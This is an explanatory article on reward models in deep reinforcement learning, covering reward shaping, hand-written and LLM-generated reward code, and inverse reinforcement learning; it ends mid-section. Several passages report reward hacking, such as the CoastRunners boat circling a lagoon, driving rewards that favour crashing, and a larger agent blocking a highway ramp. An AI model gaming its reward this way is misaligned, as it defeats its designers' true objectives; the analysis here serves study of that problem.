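# Reward models in deep reinforcement learning: their types, how they are trained, and how well they stand in for the real objective

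## What a reward model is and how the types are classified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. Well-known examples include AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of 2016, and InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow written instructions. A reward model is the function that computes the reward. It takes in what the program did, usually together with the situation at the time, and returns a number. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so a capable learner will get good at the wrong behaviour if the function scores it highly.

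### Agent, environment and return

The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to the next state. For a walking robot, the state might include joint angles and speeds, and the action might be the forces applied at the motors. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, and the action is the next piece of text. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network.

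One run produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, and a short stretch of a trajectory is a segment. The rewards along a trajectory add up to the return. Most methods discount, which means that they multiply a reward arriving $t$ steps into the run by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that late rewards count for less than early ones. Training looks for the policy with the highest return on average:

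$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\,R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward model. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The environment's transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action.

The task supplies most of what this formula needs, but usually not the reward. Gravity and friction determine where a robot's leg ends up after a push, but not whether the robot should be walking. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in their survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where the environment defines the states, actions and transitions, while the task designer has to craft the reward. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward in the environment because the agent cannot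 change it arbitrarily. This is compatible with a designer choosing what the reward should be. Outside games with a scoreboard, that choice is nearly always made by a person or by something a person built.

The true objective is what the designer wants, and the designer has to turn it into a function that a computer can evaluate at every step. Yu and colleagues give the example of the walker task in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the reward combines a bonus for survival, a term for forward movement and a penalty for control effort. No term measures walking itself. The formula is a proxy reward, a computable stand-in for the true objective, and an agent that maximizes it will walk only if walking is a good way to score. Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

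The term "reward model" has a wide and a narrow use, which causes some confusion between the two literatures. Yu and colleagues apply it to $R$ itself, even if $R$ is a few lines of hand-written code. People who work on language models usually mean a learned scorer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with trainable parameters that reflect human preferences, and sorts them by the form of the scorer: a network that outputs a number, a language model that writes out a judgement, or a preference signal implicit in the policy's own output probabilities. The wide use is better for comparing designs, because an agent trained against a bad formula has much the same problems as one trained against a bad network.

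### Three questions and seven occupied cells

In their survey, Yu and colleagues classify reward models by the source of the reward, its mechanism and, for extrinsic rewards only, the kind of feedback the model learns from. The source is either human or AI, where "AI" means a foundation model such as a large language model or a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text). The mechanism is either extrinsic, meaning the reward relates directly to the task, or intrinsic, meaning it is given for things like novelty, surprise or influence over the environment, regardless of the task. Extrinsic reward models learn from one of three kinds of feedback: demonstrations of good behaviour, descriptions of a goal, or preferences between alternatives. These categories allow eight combinations, and the survey's summary table has entries for seven of them.

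Preferences are the clearest example of a change in the source of feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people pick the better of two trajectory segments, then fitted a reward model to their choices. RL-VLM-F, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, also trains the reward model on comparisons, but a vision-language model makes them instead of people.

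Some reward models are based on a goal. Hartikainen and colleagues (2019) train a network to estimate how many time steps separate a state from the goal, and use the negative of that estimate as the reward. RoboCLIP (2023) uses a pretrained model to turn a sentence describing the goal and a video of the robot's behavior into one vector each. The reward is the dot product of the two vectors, so a video that resembles the description scores high.

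The table lists only human sources for demonstrations. The oldest entry is *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), in which Abbeel and Ng search for a reward under which an expert's recorded behaviour beats other policies by as wide a margin as possible. The curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues (2017) gives the agent an intrinsic reward equal to the size of a network's error in predicting what will happen next. Motif, which Klissarov and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds an intrinsic reward from a language model's preferences between pairs of described events.

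| | Human source | AI source |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Curiosity | Motif |
| Extrinsic, from demonstrations | Apprenticeship learning | (empty) |
| Extrinsic, from goals | Estimated steps to the goal | RoboCLIP |
| Extrinsic, from preferences | Human choices between segments | RL-VLM-F |

The survey's table is useful, but some of its labels are imprecise. Curiosity counts as "human" only in the sense that a researcher wrote the formula; nobody judges anything while the agent trains. Motif learns from preferences, but the survey leaves the feedback column blank for every intrinsic method. RoboCLIP is listed under goals, although its subtitle includes the phrase "one demonstration is enough". The table also has no row for hand-written reward code, which the survey discusses at some length as "manual reward engineering", or for reward code written by a language model, which the text also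 mentions.

The survey's larger omissions bear on how far anyone should trust a reward model. It mentions reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward in a way the designer did not want, only once, in its passage on hand-written rewards. The main text does not discuss over-optimization, in which measurements show the true objective falling while the proxy reward is still rising. It also does not discuss ensembles, in which researchers train several reward models for the same job and combine their scores, or read disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Zhong and colleagues do mention ensembles, but only in a list of remedies for reward models that perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs.

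### Many rewards, one behaviour

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so behaviour alone does not determine which reward to learn. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. For this reason, Yu and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning, the recovery of a reward from an expert's behaviour, "inherently ill-posed".

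Work on reward shaping revealed a much larger family of equivalent rewards. An agent rewarded only at the goal has to reach it by chance before it can learn anything, so designers often add extra rewards along the way. This is reward shaping, and it can go wrong even in an environment with only three states. Let A be the start, B a halfway point and G the goal, where the run ends. The agent can move from A to B, and from B to either G or A. Reaching G gives a reward of 10, every other move gives a reward of $-1$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The direct route is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, while moving between A and B forever is worth $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$, so the agent should go to G.

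Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 5 each time the agent enters B, since B is on the way to the goal. This raises the value of the direct route to $4 + 9 = 13$. But a round trip from A to B now gives a reward of 4 on the way out and $-1$ on the way back, for a total of $4 - 0.9 = 3.1$ after discounting. Each lap counts for 0.81 of the lap before, so circling forever is worth $3.1/(1-0.81)$, or about 16.3. This is more than 13, so the best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal.

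In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent "drove in circles" around its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a soccer robot that receives a bonus for getting the ball, where the accumulated reward for touching the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

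The remedy came a year after the bicycle. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign to each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pay the agent the discounted change in potential on every move:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that the move leads to. The agent trains on $R + F$. The potential can be any function of the state, which is what makes the family of equivalent rewards so large.

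In the three-state example, if B has a potential of 5 and A and G have a potential of zero, the move from A to B earns an extra $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, nearly as much as the flat bonus. The move back to A subtracts 5, but it comes one step later, so it counts as 4.5 at the start of the lap and the two changes cancel out.

| Route from A | Original reward | With the flat bonus | With the potential difference |
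|---|---|---|---|
| To B, then to G | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Between A and B for ever | −10 | 16.3 | −10 |

The cancellation does not depend on these particular numbers. Along any trajectory the potential of each state in between enters the sum twice, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, and with the same discount both times. Everything but the two ends drops out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

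If the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. If A had had a potential of 2, both routes would have lost exactly 2, and the direct one would still have been ahead by 18. The result concerns only the discounted total. Single moves on a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, as the move from A to B does, and Bahrpeyma (2026) makes this point in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* to correct a common overstatement.

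*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the last state of a run must have a potential of zero, because shaping subtracts each state's potential on the next move and the last state has no next move. If the designer had given G a potential of −30, the direct route would have dropped to about −16.3, and circling, still at −10, would have been the better choice again.

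Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other reward a designer adds to transitions may change the best policy unless more is known about the environment. For example, the flat bonus is harmless if the road from B back to A is closed and the agent can only go forward or stand still at a penalty of 1, because no run can then collect the bonus twice. Well-trained agents on this one-way road behave the same with or without the bonus, so an observer could not tell which reward they were trained on. If the road is reopened, the two rewards lead to opposite behaviour. A reward learned from behaviour in one environment can therefore fit that behaviour perfectly and still fail in another environment.

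The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but not that the agent will learn faster. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed why for agents that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future return from each action in each state. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial Q-values are higher by $\Phi(s)$. Most policies depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, so under those policies the two agents also behave identically. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at how good each state is, and a bad guess can slow learning. In goal-reaching tasks, initial values that are too low can make the time to a first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The ideal potential would be the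 true optimal value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would have little need for training. In their grid-world experiments, Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate, the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 (the chance that a move succeeds). The equivalence is less certain for neural networks, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it there.

A more important limit for learned rewards is that the guarantee is relative to $R$. Shaping preserves whatever is best under the original reward, so if that reward is a poor proxy, shaping preserves its faults. Bahrpeyma separates methods that add a term to a task reward from methods that replace it with a learned reward, as training on human preferences usually does. The 1999 theorem covers the additive methods, but it does not connect the best policy under a learned replacement to the best policy for the task.

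How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is for. If all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same best policy in the environment where the agent will work, the designer can pick any of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies, and identifies which differences between rewards each kind of data cannot settle. For preference data, the Bradley–Terry model makes the chance of preferring one segment a logistic function of the difference in total score, so adding the same constant to every step of two equally long segments doesn't change the predicted preference. Two reward models can therefore assign different rewards to every step and still train the same policy, so researchers who compare reward functions directly have developed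 distances that ignore shaping.

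## Reward code written by engineers and by language models

The simplest kind of reward model is a formula that somebody writes by hand, and the MuJoCo walker has a typical one. The walker is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, and the agent controls it by applying a torque between −1 and 1 at each of six hinges. Gymnasium's *Walker2D* page, part of the documentation of a standard library of training environments, gives the reward at each step. With the default coefficients it is

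$$r = 1 + 1 \cdot v - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $\lVert a \rVert^2$ is the sum of the six squared torques. The first term is the survival bonus. The walker collects it as long as its torso stays between 0.8 and 2.0 in height and leans by no more than 1 radian. If it breaks either rule the run ends, and otherwise the run lasts 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

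The last term hardly matters. Even with every motor at full torque, the control cost is only 0.006 per step, or 6 points over a whole run, while a walker that stands still for eight seconds earns about 1,000. The important trade-off is between speed and staying upright. Two invented gaits illustrate it, one that walks at 1 m/s and never falls, and another that sprints at 4 m/s and falls after 500 steps.

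| | Cautious gait | Sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Steps completed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Sum of squared torques per step | 0.5 | 4 |
| Return with a survival bonus of 1 | 1,999.5 | 2,498 |
| Return with a survival bonus of 3 | 3,999.5 | 3,498 |

The sprint scores higher with the default bonus, but the cautious gait scores higher with a bonus of 3. The order changes at a bonus of about 2. The coefficient looks like a technical detail, but whoever sets it is deciding whether covering 16 metres and falling over is better than covering 8 metres and staying up. The ranking also depends on the discount factor. The returns in the table are undiscounted sums. With a discount factor of 0.99, the steps lost after the fall count for so little that the bonus would have to be about 455 for the cautious gait to win.

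Even a formula this short can contain a mistake. Before version 5 of the environment, the code gave the survival bonus on steps where it counted the walker as fallen. The error was small because, by default, the run ends at the first such step.

### A boat race that the agent did not finish

The standard example of a written reward going wrong is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on the game's own score. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

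The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It trained only on the game's score, and its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, so the loop in the lagoon is a larger version of the one between A and B in the three-state example. This is mathematically fair, but the score came with the game, and OpenAI had not added a bonus to a working reward. The score was made for human players, most of whom would try to finish a race anyway. Clark and Amodei suggested learning from demonstrations or human feedback instead. They also warned that a reward computed by a neural network could have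 "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Anyone watching the boat can soon see that something is wrong, but other flaws show up only when someone works out what the reward formula implies. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) for 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They studied 10 of them in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

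One check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which the comparison could be calculated gave the crash a higher return.

A second check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. It looks for the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

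$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose that a successful one-kilometre trip is worth 100, a crash halfway is worth −50 in total, and staying parked is worth 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when $p$ is one third, or one success for every two crashes. Each crash ends a trip after half a kilometre, so the car drives one kilometre per collision on average, and any safer policy scores higher than staying parked. For that threshold to be 100,000 kilometres per collision, a crash would have to be worth about −10 million.

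Knox and colleagues used accident statistics to make a rough estimate of how often drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would still score higher by driving than by not driving. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, and the calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a wide margin for both.

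Mild crash penalties have a practical advantage, because an agent that cannot yet drive will learn from a severe penalty never to move, and may get stuck there. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward still reflects what the designer wants. They judged that 13 of the 19 rewards they studied included shaping, which is added to help the agent learn rather than to express the true objective. Examples include a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane and a penalty for changing lanes, which would also discourage a driver from moving away from a pedestrian. Eight of the shaped rewards came from papers they studied in detail, and none of those papers explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward.

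All eight research teams that explained how they chose their rewards had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, adjusted the reward's weights and trained again. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is why they found no blatant loopholes like the lagoon, since a designer would notice one and patch it. But trial and error also fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. An agent trained for longer or with a better algorithm may find behaviour that the designer never saw.

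### More capable agents and the same reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when a more capable agent trains on the same faulty reward. They used four simulated environments (road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and wrote nine proxy rewards, each paired with a formula that served as the true objective. Some proxies gave a goal the wrong weight. Others measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right one in too small an area. The researchers trained policy networks of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

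In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of those five the reward dropped suddenly at a certain size. In the clearest case, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true objective includes a short average commute, which the proxy replaces with a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp.

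Blocking the ramp scores well under the proxy reward because it can keep the average speed higher, even though one commuter never arrives. In a made-up example, nine cars drive on the highway at 20 m/s and a tenth stands still on the ramp, so the average speed is 18 m/s. If the tenth car merges and all ten slow to 17 m/s, the average falls by 1 m/s. A small network can fail to discover this strategy, and its designer would then have no reason to doubt the reward.

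The nine cases do not show how often written rewards fail, because the researchers chose the flaws. The insulin case is also debatable, since its proxy is the patient's health risk and its "true" reward is the patient's expected cost, and many doctors would swap the labels. Greater capability was sometimes harmless. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible flew better and also scored more points, although some found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. When another Riverraid reward put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did no damage, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell.

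Checking that a proxy correlates with the true objective on sample runs can miss a bad proxy. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the correlation was positive even where the true reward later fell. The check is still useful, since very high correlations went with no reward hacking and the one negative correlation went with the worst hacking. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

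### Eureka: a language model writes the code

Designing rewards by trial and error is slow for people. In a 2023 survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners who replied said they worked this way, and 89 percent said their rewards were suboptimal. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to automate the designer's loop of writing a reward, training on it and revising it.

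GPT-4 receives a sentence describing the task, such as "to open the cabinet door", and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables, excluding any existing reward code. It is instructed to write a Python function that uses only those variables and returns the total reward and a list of its components. GPT-4 writes 16 candidates independently. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.

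For each working candidate, Eureka trains a policy from scratch in simulation and scores it with a success measure supplied by the task's creators. For the cabinet, this measure is 1 if the door is open far enough and 0 otherwise. Eureka then sends the best candidate back to GPT-4 with a summary of how training went, and GPT-4 writes 16 variations. Each search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five separate searches, so one task can use up to 400 candidate rewards. This is practical only because the simulator runs thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors.

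Ma and colleagues call the training summary "reward reflection". It lists the value of every reward component, and of the success measure, at regular points during training. They also advise GPT-4 in the prompt to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that barely changes, because the agent has not managed to improve it. When the summary included only the success measure, the average score on one of the two groups of tasks fell by 28.6 percent. Revision also helped, with two rounds of 16 candidates giving better rewards than 32 first attempts.

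In one example from the paper, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. Over several rounds, GPT-4 made the reward for correct rotation steeper, changed how the distance between fingertips and object enters the score, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. The penalty is strange because it starts when the object's angular speed passes 0.5 and then shrinks exponentially as the speed rises. At a speed of 1.5, the penalty is less than 1 percent of what it is just above 0.5. The search keeps whatever code leads to success, even if it doesn't make sense to a reader, but a reader can at least find the problem by looking at the code.

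### How strong the comparison with human rewards is

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. The human baseline was each task's original reward, written by the researchers who designed the task. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 percent. In the results section, Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on all 9 tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83 percent, so the abstract's figure seems to include ties.

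The human rewards had an advantage in training because the benchmarks' creators had tuned the settings to make them work. Eureka had an advantage in selection, since it could choose from hundreds of candidates using the same success measure that decided the final comparison, whereas each human reward was a single finished function. The result shows that a language model can beat experts' published rewards when it can generate and test many candidates, but not that GPT-4 understands reward design better than the experts do. Its first attempts were worse than the human rewards on average.

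When Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from the human-written reward, the result beat both that reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried, even where the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a formula.

### Readable variables and a measure of success

Eureka needs a set of named variables for its reward code to use, which a simulator provides but the real world often does not. A simulator records exactly how far a cabinet door has moved, while a robot in a kitchen has only a camera image. Text2Reward, a similar method by Xie and colleagues, has the same requirement, so an expert first has to represent the environment as a hierarchy of Python classes (*Discovering Temporal Structure*, 2025). Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that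 rewards of this kind suit simulations and heavily instrumented settings, but are less suitable for open-ended physical scenes, where the relevant variables are noisy, incomplete or missing. This limitation is one reason researchers are interested in rewards computed from images.

The other requirement is the success measure, which is used to choose the survivor of each round as well as the final winner. It can even make up for a bad task description. In the official description that Eureka uses for the task DoorCloseInward, the goal is to open a closed door. Only the success measure would catch this mistake. It depends on whether the two door handles are close together, so a reward that follows the description literally would score badly and drop out.

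A success measure is also a proxy; the one for the running humanoid, for example, counts only forward progress. In a variant of Eureka for tasks with no success measure, a person watches the robot and writes comments, which GPT-4 uses to revise the reward. The humanoid trained this way ran a bit more slowly with a steadier gait, and a large majority of 20 people who saw videos of both preferred it to the one that Eureka had optimized for speed.

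### Later methods for generating reward code

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to remove both requirements. Their system, LEARN-Opt, works from a written description of the robot and the task. A language model writes the candidate rewards and three programs that analyse the recorded behaviour, each using its own measure of success. The system then selects the best candidate by a vote among the three programs.

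LEARN-Opt was compared with Eureka on five tasks. Both methods used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, and each was run ten times. The table gives performance on random seeds that neither search had used.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average run | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
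| Quadcopter, distance to target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On every task, the average run of either method produced a worse reward than the simulator's own, and only the best of ten runs was competitive. This shows how much depends on repeated search, though it does not overturn the original Eureka result, which used a stronger model and twice as many candidates per round. The gap between average and best runs also weakens the claim that LEARN-Opt needs no human measure of success. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best of the ten runs with measures they had defined themselves, and a user without such measures would not know which run to keep. When they also gave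 LEARN-Opt those measures during the search, the average ant speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the runs varied much less.

Other successors try to make the search more efficient or the code simpler. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) diagnoses why a particular reward failed and makes a targeted repair, instead of searching broadly, and tests this mainly on small grid worlds. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a long task into subtasks so that the language model can write a short reward for each. In *EvoNav* (2026), a robot navigation system, the language model receives each candidate's raw results on several objectives, rather than only a ranking, and can adjust the code where a candidate is weak.

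A stronger language model does not remove the difficulty. *medR* (2026) tests reward code written by several models for medical treatment decisions, where the agent learns from existing records and cannot experiment on patients. In the sepsis task, GPT-5's reward led to a policy that scored 0.73 on survival but only 0.50 on competence. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent was pursuing survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. Their own method, which constrains the reward to a potential-based form, gave more balanced results, though on criteria they had set themselves.

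## Inferring a reward from demonstrations with adversarial training

Many people who could not write a reward formula for parking a car can park one. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of such behaviour and works backwards to a reward that explains them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for finding one. If the reward depends only on the state, the test for optimality is short. The expert's action $a^*$ is optimal in state $s$ if, for every other action $a$,

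$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^*)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

Here $P$ is the transition function and $V(s')$ is the expert's expected return from $s'$. The reward in $s$ is the same for every action, so it drops out, as Oh shows in the course slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many rewards pass this test, and later methods differ mainly in how they choose among them.

### Matching an expert's averages

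Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer picks in advance. Their highway-driving simulator had 15 features, according to course slides from the University of Toronto. Five described the car's position among the lanes and shoulders, and ten recorded whether another car was in the same lane at various distances. The teacher's demonstration lasted one minute.

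With a reward like this, the return depends only on the total of each feature. Suppose an expert spends 40 seconds of every minute in the right lane and 5 seconds close behind another car. A learner with the same totals gets the same return, whatever the weights are. If the learner's totals are 38 and 6 instead, and the weight vector has length at most 1, the two returns differ by at most $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}$, or about 2.2.

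Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between choosing reward weights under which the expert scores higher than every policy found so far and training a new policy on those weights. It stops when no choice of weights makes the expert score significantly higher than all of those policies. They proved that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

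The guarantee assumes that the features can express what the expert cares about. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) raises another problem, which arises when the demonstrator makes mistakes. To match an imperfect demonstrator's averages, the learner has to mix several policies. Many mixtures match them, and the 2004 method gives no way to choose among them.

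### A probability for every trajectory

Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's averages and is otherwise as spread out as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. When actions have predictable results, this gives a Boltzmann distribution:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$ and $Z$, the normalizing constant, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take an environment with only three trajectories, whose returns are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so $Z$ is 11.11 and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An expert of this kind usually takes the best route and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones.

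Training adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. If five of ten demonstrations follow the first trajectory, three the second and two the third, the current returns make the first trajectory too likely and the other two too unlikely. Training then lowers the first return relative to the others until the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

This model resolves the ambiguity in the reward's scale, which now reflects how consistently the expert acts on the reward. Doubling all three returns, for example, would raise the probability of the best trajectory from 0.67 to 0.87. Potential-based shaping still cannot be detected from the probabilities, because it shifts every return by the same constant, which cancels out.

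Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described the road network's more than 300,000 segments with 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
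|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probabilities set action by action (lowest-cost route) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over the action-by-action model is statistically significant but small. The two models differ more in the probabilities they assign to routes. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first road, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each.

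### Estimating the normalizing constant

Raising the reward everywhere doesn't improve the fit, because it raises $Z$ as well. Computing $Z$ exactly requires accounting for every possible trajectory, and 100 two-way choices already produce about $10^{30}$ of them. On a road map, dynamic programming avoids listing them all, because routes that pass through the same junction share the rest of the calculation. This method needs a known map with a manageable number of states, whereas a robot arm has continuous joint angles, and its designer usually has no exact model of what happens when the gripper touches something.

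Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate $Z$ from samples instead. If a policy produces trajectories with probability $q(\tau)$, then

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\!\left[\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\right]$$

In the three-trajectory example, a policy that picks uniformly gives an estimate of 22.2, 8.2 or 3.0, depending on which trajectory it picks. These average 11.1, but the average of only a few samples could be far off. If the policy picks the trajectories with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, every sample gives exactly 11.1. The best sampler is therefore a policy that has learned to follow the current reward, with the right amount of randomness.

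The algorithm improves the reward and the policy together. It runs the policy, uses the new samples to update the reward, trains the policy a little further on that reward, and repeats. Earlier methods had to solve the whole reinforcement learning problem again each time the reward changed.

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed robot, after people had guided its arm through each task 25 to 30 times. One task was to place a plate in a dish rack. A hand-written cost function for this task had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded in every trial, while relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which does not adapt its samples, never did.

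The other task, pouring almonds into a cup, shows a weakness of the learned reward. The policy trained alongside the reward succeeded 84.7 percent of the time, but a new policy trained on the same reward for a new cup position succeeded only 34 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that the reward explained the demonstrations only locally, so it was unreliable far from the situations the robot had sampled. They had also added two regularization terms, one to make the reward change smoothly and another to make it rise steadily over a demonstration. The second term assumes that the task is to reach a goal, so part of the reward's structure came from the designers rather than the demonstrations.

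### The link to generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train together. The generator produces samples, such as images. The discriminator outputs the probability $D$ that a sample came from the real data and not from the generator. In imitation learning the real data are the expert's trajectories and the generator is the policy. If the expert produces a trajectory with probability $p_E(\tau)$ and the policy produces it with probability $q(\tau)$, the best possible discriminator is

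$$D(\tau) = \frac{p_E(\tau)}{p_E(\tau) + q(\tau)}$$

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, observed that a policy's $q$ is available and need not be learned. They put it into the discriminator directly, and replaced the unknown $p_E$ with the Boltzmann formula:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}$$

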